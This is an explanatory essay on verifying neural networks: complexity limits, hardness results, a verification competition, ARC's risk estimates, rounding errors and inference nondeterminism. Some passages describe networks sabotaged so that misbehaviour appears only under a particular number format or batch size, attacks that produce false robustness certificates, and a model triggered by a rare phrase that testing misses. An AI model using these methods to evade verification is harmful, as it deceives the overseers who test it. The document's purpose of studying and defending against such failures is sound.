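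A single pass through a transformer behaves like a shallow circuit. A circuit is a set of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the transformer's number of layers is fixed. If the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits, the circuit needs only "and", "or" and "not" gates, which may have any number of inputs. Such circuits can't tell whether most of their inputs are 1 once the input is long enough. Theorists therefore usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the prompt length, to about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. The transformer then stays within a class called TC⁰, whose circuits also have gates that output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the transformer stays in TC⁰ even if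 the network widens as prompts get longer, as long as the width grows only polynomially.

Researchers believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, this limit on what a network can compute gives little assurance about safety, since a network doesn't need much computing power to output a harmful instruction.

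A transformer can do much more if it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back, a process called chain of thought. With a polynomial number of these tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number, it can simulate any Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out from these records which symbol is now under the head. Suppose the head starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left. The transformer adds up the moves and finds that the head is on square 1. It then uses attention to find the last step at which the head was on that square, the second, and reads the symbol written then.

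*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains the gain in terms of circuits. Each new token can hold the output of one gate, so a shallow transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate a circuit of T gates, however deep the circuit is. These constructions show that suitable weights exist but, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out, not that training will find them.

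A deployed transformer is a finite machine. It stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a 256,000-token window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a window can hold about 10^1,280,000 different texts. If the model has no tools and always picks the most likely token, the text in the window is its entire state. An agent's state also includes its files and notes, so it is larger but still finite.

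All three descriptions are correct, but they describe different things. The circuit describes one pass through the model, the Turing machine describes what longer and longer chains of thought could do, and the finite machine describes the product that people use. A proof that a problem is undecidable for Turing machines doesn't carry over to the finite machine, but it strongly suggests that checking the finite machine will take a lot of computation.

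### How hard it is to verify a network

Each unit in the ACAS Xu networks is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns an input x into max(0, x). Deciding whether some input in a given range leads a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for everything in NP. Here a solution is an input that causes a violation, which one can check by running the network once.

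The usual way to show that a problem is this hard is to turn logical puzzles into instances of it. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has to make a list of statements true together, each of the form "a or b or not c". A single ReLU can test this statement by computing

max(0, c − a − b),

where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The result is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to make the statement false, and otherwise it is 0. Two more ReLUs for each variable x can compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends, so the specification can exclude values in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems built on this principle. Its networks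 have only one hidden layer, so a shallow network can be as hard to verify as a deep one.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a similar question for transformers, which is whether any input makes a given transformer output 1. They consider encoders, which read a whole text and give a verdict on it. If an encoder should output 1 only for texts in which every key has a value after it, a verifier has to show that no text that breaks this rule gets a 1. They chose a very simple question so that their results about its difficulty would also apply to harder ones.

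| Network | Limits | Can one procedure always answer? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed number of inputs | Yes, NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | None on length, and precision grows with the logarithm of the length | No |
| Transformer encoder | Text of at most n tokens | Yes, NP-complete or worse |
| Transformer encoder | None on length, but numbers have a fixed number of bits | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard if position codes are unrestricted |

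The undecidable case relies on a tiling puzzle. Given a set of square tiles and rules for which may lie side by side or one above another, the puzzle is to determine whether they can fill a triangle of some size, starting and ending with specified tiles. No procedure solves every such puzzle, because successive rows of tiles can represent successive stages of a Turing machine's tape. Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that takes a list of tiles, row by row, as input. Attention gives each position access to the next tile in its row and the tile in the same column of the next row. The transformer outputs 1 only if all the rules hold, so it outputs 1 for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. As in Trakhtenbrot's theorem, the problem is undecidable because the size has no limit.

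A limit on length removes this difficulty. The problem is then NP-complete if we measure the verifier's work against the limit itself, but NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in the limit, which is four for a limit of 1,000. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions we can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

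Fixed-width numbers also make the problem decidable, even for texts of any length. Numbers with b bits have at most 2^b values, so attention can't distinguish very long texts well. Sälzer and colleagues consider transformers whose position codes repeat after a certain number of tokens. If a very long text produces a 1, one can cut out stretches whose length is a multiple of that number, and the remaining tokens keep their position codes. The shortened text still produces a 1, and its length is at most exponential in the size of the transformer. A verifier can therefore stop searching at that length, though for a real model it would never reach it.

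These undecidability and hardness proofs use simplified attention that selects only the best-matching positions. Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues left that case open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports a later proof that verification is also undecidable for softmax transformers with unlimited precision. All these results concern the worst possible networks and verifiers that must always give a correct answer. A trained transformer might be much easier to verify, and a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer is still possible.

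### The networks in a verification competition

The 2025 verification competition is a good guide to what researchers now attempt. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing for each set. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The right kind of turn advice for ranges of positions and speeds |
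| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The same verdict for sentences with similar meanings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label after tiny changes to a picture |
| Power-grid models | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted power flows that nearly satisfy the grid's constraints |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

A network can be included in the competition without any tool having verified it. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include VGGNet16 or the vision transformers in the main contest, so the organisers put both in a secondary track. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16.

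The transformers in the competition were also heavily simplified, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They label about 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Each problem is to determine whether one picture, made up of 3,072 numbers, keeps its label when every number can change by at most 1/255. If the numbers can change only in whole steps of 1/255, each can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵. A successful proof covers all of them at once, usually by calculating upper and lower bounds on what each layer can output, so a large number of cases doesn't by itself make a proof impossible. But the proof covers only one picture and its close neighbours.

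Language is harder, because it has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in brightness. For the sentence classifiers, the researchers use rephrasings instead. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which may place another rephrasing outside the box, where the small network may misclassify it.

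How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. One set of problems comes from Relusplitter, a program that converts a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. Another set uses networks trained in ways meant to make them easier to verify. Both sets support building a system for verification instead of trying to verify whatever training produces.

Some tools give up proof to handle bigger networks. One entrant, NNV, includes a method for this that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after sampling many inputs, a verdict its developer describes as unsound. The organisers gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and they included problems with hidden violations to catch tools that wrongly report that a property holds.

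### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, aims for something weaker than a proof. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's own view, describes a plan in which developers would calculate this estimate during training and adjust the model until it was low enough.

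ARC calls its estimates mechanistic, a term it has not precisely defined. The main idea is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The researcher gives the example of estimating what proportion of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 520 of 1,000 tested numbers do. A pollster would estimate 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect 50 per cent and treats the numbers as unrelated to one another. The sample contains 20 more such numbers than expected, so the estimator adds 20 to its total for all 2³⁰ numbers, which gives about 50.000002 per cent.

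The same caution would matter for a model that behaves well in tests and badly on one rare phrase. If the phrase is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random ten-token prompt matches it with probability 1 in 10⁵⁰, so random testing will almost certainly never find it. A calculation from the weights might detect the mechanism that responds to the phrase without any example of the bad behaviour. The finite-state method is hopeless because it has to go through the prompts one at a time, which this calculation wouldn't have to do.

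ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for every type of network some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC's best result so far concerns the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, on random inputs. The method starts with statistics that describe the spread of the inputs, computes the corresponding statistics layer by layer, and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. The result holds on average over random weights, but training makes weights very far from random. ARC hopes to identify the structure that training adds and give it to the estimator as advice. The researcher says they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

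Even a good estimate would not be a formal guarantee. The estimator relies on assumptions that may be false, such as that two quantities are unrelated, so the true risk could be higher than the estimate. It would fall short of a sound bound on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for verifiers. Training against the estimate makes this worse, because it favours weights for which the estimator understates the risk. ARC therefore wants estimators that stay accurate under such training, and it expects to need access to the whole training process. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a mechanism could be hidden that well in a model's weights, nobody could find it by studying the finished model, but someone who had watched the training might have seen it form.

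## Whether deployed networks compute what the proof assumes

Even when a network is small enough to verify, the proof usually treats it as an exact function of real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results. Those results can also change with the number of other people using the same server. The differences are usually too small to notice, but an attacker may try to exploit them.

### Rounding and the order of addition

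A floating-point format stores each number as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. With three decimal digits, 1,000 is 1.00 × 10³ and the next number the format can represent is 1.01 × 10³, or 1,010. If a computer using this format adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result from 1,004 to 1,000.

Real computers use binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 of them, so it can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 2²⁴ + 1. That number lies halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the standard rounding rule turns it into 2²⁴. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

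| Sum, from left to right | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ + 1, which rounds to 2²⁴ | 0 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the 64-bit format, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

In exact arithmetic, the order in which numbers are added never matters, and programmers take advantage of this to make networks fast. Each unit of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the software divides this work among the parallel parts of a chip in whatever way is quickest. The resulting rounding errors are normally tiny. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, 0.

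### Robustness, and two kinds of soundness

Most research on rounding in verified networks concerns a property called robustness. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to a class, for example by deciding which digit a handwritten figure shows. It gives every class a score and picks the highest. A classifier N is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if every input x′ satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ N(x′) = N(x),

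where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. A robustness certificate is a verifier's claim to have proved this for a particular x and ε. If the network reads a picture as a 7, a certificate means that no change to the pixels of size ε or less will make it read a different digit. It doesn't mean that the picture really shows a 7.

The certificate might apply to either of two functions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write f(x) for the network's output in exact arithmetic and r(x, E) for its output in a deployment environment E, which includes the number format, hardware, software libraries and order of additions. If that order can vary between runs, r(x, E) is the set of all possible outputs. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs always hold for f, and practically sound if they always hold for every output in r(x, E).

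In the adequacy claim, f is the model and r is the deployed system. Taken literally, the claim is false if rounding changes even the last digit of an output. A certificate can still be true of the deployed network if the verifier allows enough margin for rounding error.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations, which is why Katz and colleagues did not claim strict soundness for Reluplex. A verifier can handle this by using exact fractions or by always rounding in the cautious direction. Its conclusions are then correct for f but can still be wrong for r.

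### Certificates that turned out to be false

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on that this can happen, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to be complete as well as sound, so it should certify even inputs that are only just robust. That leaves no margin for rounding error.

One attack on the verifier MIPVerify started with a picture that it certified and dimmed the picture until it was only just certified. The attack then used the verifier to find the nearby picture that came closest to changing class, and made tiny random changes to that picture until the deployed network misclassified it. This was tried on 32 pictures from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with five ways of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics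 chips. It exposed a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded with 25 of the 32 pictures for a fast graphics-chip method with large rounding errors, but with only 6 for another method on the same chip.

All of these certificates were for pictures dimmed to the borderline, which limits what they show about everyday use. Less precise verifiers also have some accidental protection. One such verifier, CROWN, which often underestimates robustness, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the dimmed versions. However, Jia and Rinard then designed a small network that CROWN certified and all five implementations got wrong. CROWN's underestimates may be enough protection for a network that a company trained itself, but not for one supplied by an attacker.

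Jia and Rinard reject the idea of allowing for rounding error by verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the difference. They recommend that verifiers calculate a bound on the rounding error and state which implementations it covers. Another option is to restrict the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the errors, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the errors completely.

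### Networks that depend on where they run

Many verifiers calculate their lower and upper limits with interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This seems to take care of rounding, but it does so only for the order of addition that the verifier uses. The three-digit format shows the problem:

| Sum, from left to right | Verifier's interval | What the computer gets |
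|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 + 2 + 1,000 − 1,000 | 10 to 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 2 − 1,000 | 0 to 30 | 0 |

The correct answer is 10, and both intervals contain it, so the method is theoretically sound. But if the verifier uses the first order and the deployed network uses the second, the verifier will have "proved" that the output is 10 when the network outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Interval arithmetic always gives correct bounds on the exact answer. Its lower bound also holds for the deployed network if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that gives the lowest possible output, and its upper bound holds if the verifier uses the order that gives the highest. But if the environment allows every order, the interval misses a possible output for some inputs and some orders the verifier might choose. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't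 reliably give the lowest output, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general, as verifying a ReLU network is. Methods that track how values depend on one another don't help, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very similar.

To find out whether this matters in practice, they altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on its environment. One altered version responded to the number format and another to the order of addition:

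| Version responds to | Environment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 64-bit | 98.11% |
| Number format | 32-bit | 0.11% |
| Order of addition | Graphics chip, ten pictures at a time | 98.11% |
| Order of addition | Same chip and software, one picture at a time | 0.11% |

The two rows in each pair use the same weights and test pictures. The bad behaviour needs no special input, so a developer who tests such a network in the wrong environment will see nothing unusual, however many pictures they use.

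Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test pictures. Since each altered network could misclassify almost everything in some environment, a practically sound verifier would have certified none of the pictures. All ten configurations failed on the network that responded to the number format and on the hardest of three networks that responded to order. All ten passed on the easiest of the three, and four passed on the middle one, apparently by luck.

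The failure on the hardest network is less alarming than it sounds, because its bad behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments tested. The failure on the network that responded to the number format is more serious, because its bad behaviour was observed directly. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce either network, so the result matters most to people who verify networks they got from someone else, who are among those with the most reason to want a proof.

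Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment. For example, if the order of addition is fixed and known, a verifier that copies it exactly is practically sound.

### Bounding the rounding error separately

Another way to cover every order is to calculate the largest possible rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for a fast kind of certificate.

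The method starts with the margin, which is the winning class's score minus a rival's. A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the margin can change: if the input moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d. An input with margin m is therefore robust if

m > L × ε

for every rival. Suppose that L is 5 and ε is 0.3. No permitted change can reduce the margin by more than 1.5, so the certifier accepts a picture with a margin of 2 and rejects one with a margin of 1. The rejected picture may also be robust, because L is usually an overestimate.

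This overestimate might be large enough to absorb any rounding error. To find out, Murray attacked a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact fractions. He first searched for false certificates at any radius and found some for all three of its networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He then tried ordinary test pictures at the standard radii, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, and found no false certificates.

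Murray then altered the networks' weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger while hardly changing the exact function. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, and he found that 24 of these certificates were false. He found 204 false certificates (2.5 per cent) for a network that classifies pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9 per cent) for the CIFAR-10 network. His search could have missed others.

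The certifier's proofs were trustworthy for normally trained networks only because the rounding errors happened to be small, which the certifier never checked. The formal proof of the certifier's code did not guard against these errors, because the code was working as intended.

One can't fix this by increasing L. However close two inputs are, rounding can make their outputs differ by some fixed amount, so no Lipschitz constant describes the deployed network. Murray keeps the constant for the exact network and subtracts two error terms:

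m̂ − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m̂ is the margin that the deployed network produces at x. E₁ is the largest possible difference between this margin and the exact network's margin at x, and E₂ is the largest possible difference between the two networks' margins at any other input within ε of x. The argument goes from the deployed network to the exact network at x, then from x to x′ within the exact network, and finally back to the deployed network at x′. With m̂ = 2 and L × ε = 1.5, a margin of 0.5 is left for the two error terms, so the certificate holds if they are 0.1 and 0.2 but not if they are both 0.3.

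The certifier works out the error terms layer by layer. It takes the largest possible error from the previous layer, multiplies it by the most that the current layer can amplify it, and adds the new rounding errors that this layer could introduce. Leaving aside extremely small numbers, the error in a sum of n products in the 32-bit format is at most

(1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1

times the total size of the products, ignoring their signs. This holds for every order of addition, so the verifier doesn't have to search for the worst one. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and for n = 3,072 the limit is about 0.018 per cent. (The certifier must also check that no number becomes too large for the format, since the formula doesn't apply if one does.)

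The price is that some robust inputs lose their certificates. These are the percentages of test inputs that Murray's certifier approved:

| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
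| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For the last column, the certifier also runs each network in the 64-bit format before deployment and measures how much the 32-bit results differ from the 64-bit ones. It can then replace some worst-case figures with smaller ones that are still safe.

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the inputs compared with the radius ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as large as ε, while a typical input for letters and digits is 35 times as large. Larger inputs produce larger rounding errors, but the changes the certifier must rule out are equally small. The size of the network is not the cause, because the network for letters and digits has the same design and loses only about 1 percentage point.

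Murray's certifier rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. It also certified nothing at the standard radii for the altered networks, which is the safe result when rounding errors are that large. He compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for the network's rounding and can handle networks of this size. In its own 32-bit configuration, ERAN verified almost nothing on four of the five networks he tested them on.

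Some parts of the guarantee still have to be trusted. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python with no such proof. He developed both with AI tools, and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. The theory also assumes standard rounding and does not cover routines written for particular chips, operations that combine several steps into one, or accelerators that use short number formats. In his experiments, Murray ran the networks with a simple program that does one operation at a time on an ordinary processor. A company that runs the same weights on optimised graphics-chip software would need separate evidence that the software meets the theory's assumptions.

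The number format limits the method most. In a 16-bit format with 11 binary digits, the same formula gives a worst-case error of about 350 per cent for a sum of 3,072 products, and Murray's certifier approved no inputs in that format. Actual errors are far smaller, but the proof cannot establish this.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Large language models usually run in short number formats on software tuned for particular chips, conditions that Murray leaves out. The resulting rounding errors have effects that ordinary users can notice. A language model gives a score to every token that could come next. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises an experiment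 in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual explanation is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, so their results are added in an unpredictable order. If a chip multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit. The software that runs language models generally fixes the order in which the cores' results are combined to avoid this problem.

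The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up each sum. In a large batch, every core can be given whole sums to do. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add their results at the end. In the three-digit format, one core adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 2 from left to right gets 1,000. If two cores take half each, they get 1,000 and 6, which add up to 1,006, and this rounds to 1,010.

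Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch even though the user can't control which batch a request joins. In Szász and colleagues' terms, the other users are part of the environment E.

Changing the last digit of a token's score usually doesn't affect the reply. But if two tokens have almost the same score, the change can switch which one is higher. The model then continues from a different token, so everything it writes afterwards may be different.

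*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even when requests were sent one at a time, with nothing else in the batch. They came from prefix caching, in which a server stores its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. The server then has fewer tokens to process at once, which can change how it divides up the sums. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the software running the model changed. A shift that large was not typical, but it would be enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

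This is a problem for safety testing, because a laboratory that tests a model one prompt at a time is not testing exactly the function that a busy server computes. For a normally trained model, the difference is probably like an occasional random change of wording, which repeated tests would average out. For a sabotaged model, repeating the tests might not reveal the difference. One of the altered classifiers went from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent accuracy when the batch grew from one picture to ten. That was a small network for reading digits, and the experiment doesn't show how easily anyone could do the same to a language model.

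### The cost of deterministic inference

The small programs that carry out a model's individual operations on a graphics chip are called kernels. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies to the test prompt were identical.

The new kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In one test reported in the forum thread on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them, about 62 per cent longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent.

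On a shared server, enforcing determinism can also slow the service for users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch required determinism, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56 per cent. It instead generates tokens at full speed, checks them afterwards in a fixed way, and redoes any that fail, so only the requests that need determinism incur the extra work. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but pads their inputs to a controlled shape, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant inference. These results suggest that the slowdown is shrinking quickly, though the papers used different models and workloads, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

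It is harder to establish whether the deterministic modes are really deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that nobody had formally defined determinism for a whole inference system. They call a system deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random number generator get bit-for-bit identical scores and tokens, up to the length of the shorter reply. The model, hardware and software settings must be the same, but the other requests, the contents of the cache and the server's scheduling may differ.

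They tested the deterministic modes of two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, as well as Vosti, a system of their own. Each test compared the complete list of next-token scores from two runs that should have matched. These are some of the results for two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B:

| What differed between the runs | vLLM's mode, Llama | vLLM's mode, Gemma | Vosti, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
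| Other requests in the batch | 296 of 296 matched | 193 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| Size of the pieces in which the system read the prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Whether the model wrote the preceding text or received it in the prompt | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Whether the system reused cached results | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

SGLang's deterministic mode also produced every kind of mismatch on Gemma. One cause, in both SGLang and vLLM, was a kernel that chose its method partly by the length of the longest text in the batch. A mismatch doesn't necessarily change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues say it need not be a bug, since the developers may never have intended to cover that case. But an engineer who tested only Llama with vLLM might well have concluded that the problem was solved.

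Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also has a proof, which relies on an invariant like the one for the water tank: every cached result is identical to what the system would get by processing the same text with an empty cache. Each step preserves the invariant, so it holds however many requests arrive and however often the cache fills up. A second proof shows that the kernels apply the same operations to a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch.

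The main program has 14,000 lines of working code, and its proof has about 65,000 lines. The proof assumes that several things are correct, including the tool that checks the kernels, the link between the two proofs, the compiler and the chip. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and either program's normal mode.

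Determinism is also much weaker than correctness. Qin and colleagues note that a system which gives every token a score of zero, and always outputs the same token, would satisfy their definition. The proof does not show that two different chips, compilers or number formats will agree. Determinism reduces r(x, E) from a set of possible outputs to a single one, which Szász and colleagues consider a great advantage for building a practically sound verifier. Such a verifier would still have to follow the exact sequence of roundings through billions of weights, and its certificate would cover only the chip and settings it modelled.

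## Whether hardware and connections do only what the model allows

Even a verifier that accounted for every rounding step would rely on the assumptions that the chip does its arithmetic correctly, that nobody learns anything from how long the arithmetic takes, and that data enters and leaves only through the channels in the model. Each of these assumptions has failed in real systems. Sometimes a better model restored the guarantee, but in several cases engineers also had to change the machine.

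### What the seL4 proofs cover

An operating-system kernel shares a computer's memory and processor among the other programs and keeps those programs apart. The seL4 kernel probably has the most thorough proofs of any kernel. Some prove that its specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission), availability and confidentiality. Another proves that about 10,000 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. For some configurations, a further proof shows that the machine code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

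seL4's developers report no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the code that relies on assumptions about hardware. This is their own count, but researchers who tested the CompCert compiler found the same pattern. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions, and these are the main ones:

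| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a proper starting state |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they don't affect its behaviour |
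| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they never misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel |
| Information channels | The model includes every channel through which a secret could leak |

The developers say they know the last assumption to be false. They regard an explicit list of assumptions as a strength, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific claims instead of thousands of lines of code. That argument is good for the assembly and boot code, which an expert can read in full, but weaker for the information channels, because nobody has a complete list of the ways information can leave a chip.

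### Spectre and Meltdown

The confidentiality proof compares pairs of runs that start in the same state except for a secret, which a program called High holds and a program called Low must not learn. If everything Low can observe is the same in both runs, High has leaked nothing. The result depends on what the model counts as observable, and seL4's model includes the contents of memory but not the time.

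A modern processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the time a read takes can reveal whether the data was in the cache. Reading from the cache might take 4 clock cycles, and reading from main memory 200. If High and Low share a cache, Low can fill it with its own data, wait while High runs, and then time how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show where High's activity pushed Low's data out.

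A processor's instruction-set architecture describes its instructions and serves as a contract between chip makers and programmers. It specifies what value a memory read returns but not how long the read takes, so chip makers are free to improve their caches.

For a long time, the worst leaks of this kind seemed to require a malicious program on High's side that signalled to Low through the cache. Spectre, published in January 2018, showed that a program with no malicious code could be enough. Processors predict which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and under the instruction-set architecture it is as if the work never happened. But data fetched during that work stays in the cache. An attacker could steer a non-malicious program into discarded work that left traces of a secret, then recover the secret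 by timing. Meltdown, published at the same time, exploited a similar gap in many Intel processors. When a program tried to read memory it was not allowed to read, the attempt failed as the contract required, but only after the processor had briefly worked with the forbidden value.

The seL4 theorems remained valid because their model doesn't include the discarded work. Researchers found the attacks by studying real processors, and nobody could have found them by rechecking the proofs.

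### When a subset of the permitted behaviour leaks

The model of the water tank can allow more behaviour than the real system has without invalidating a proof of safety. Adding the cache to the model is harder because the property to be proved is confidentiality, and extra behaviour in the model can hide a leak.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, give the example of a function that should return a random number. Its specification allows it to return any integer. A version that always returns a secret meets this specification, since the secret is an integer, but it obviously leaks. With a one-bit secret and a one-bit output, the specification allows four combinations:

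| Secret | Output | Allowed by the specification | Produced by the leaky version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a program holds a secret bit and outputs a bit, so that there are four possible combinations of secret and output. If all four can occur, an output of 1 doesn't reveal the secret, but it does if the only runs that can occur are those where the output equals the secret. Removing runs can therefore break confidentiality, which depends on how runs compare with one another, although it can't violate a safety property, which applies to each run separately.

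seL4's developers had avoided this problem by writing a specification that leaves no choice about anything an observer can see. Buckley and colleagues couldn't do the same for timing. The time depends on the exact sequence of memory accesses, which chip makers deliberately leave unspecified, and even a complete description of a modern processor would be far too complicated to reason about.

### Time protection

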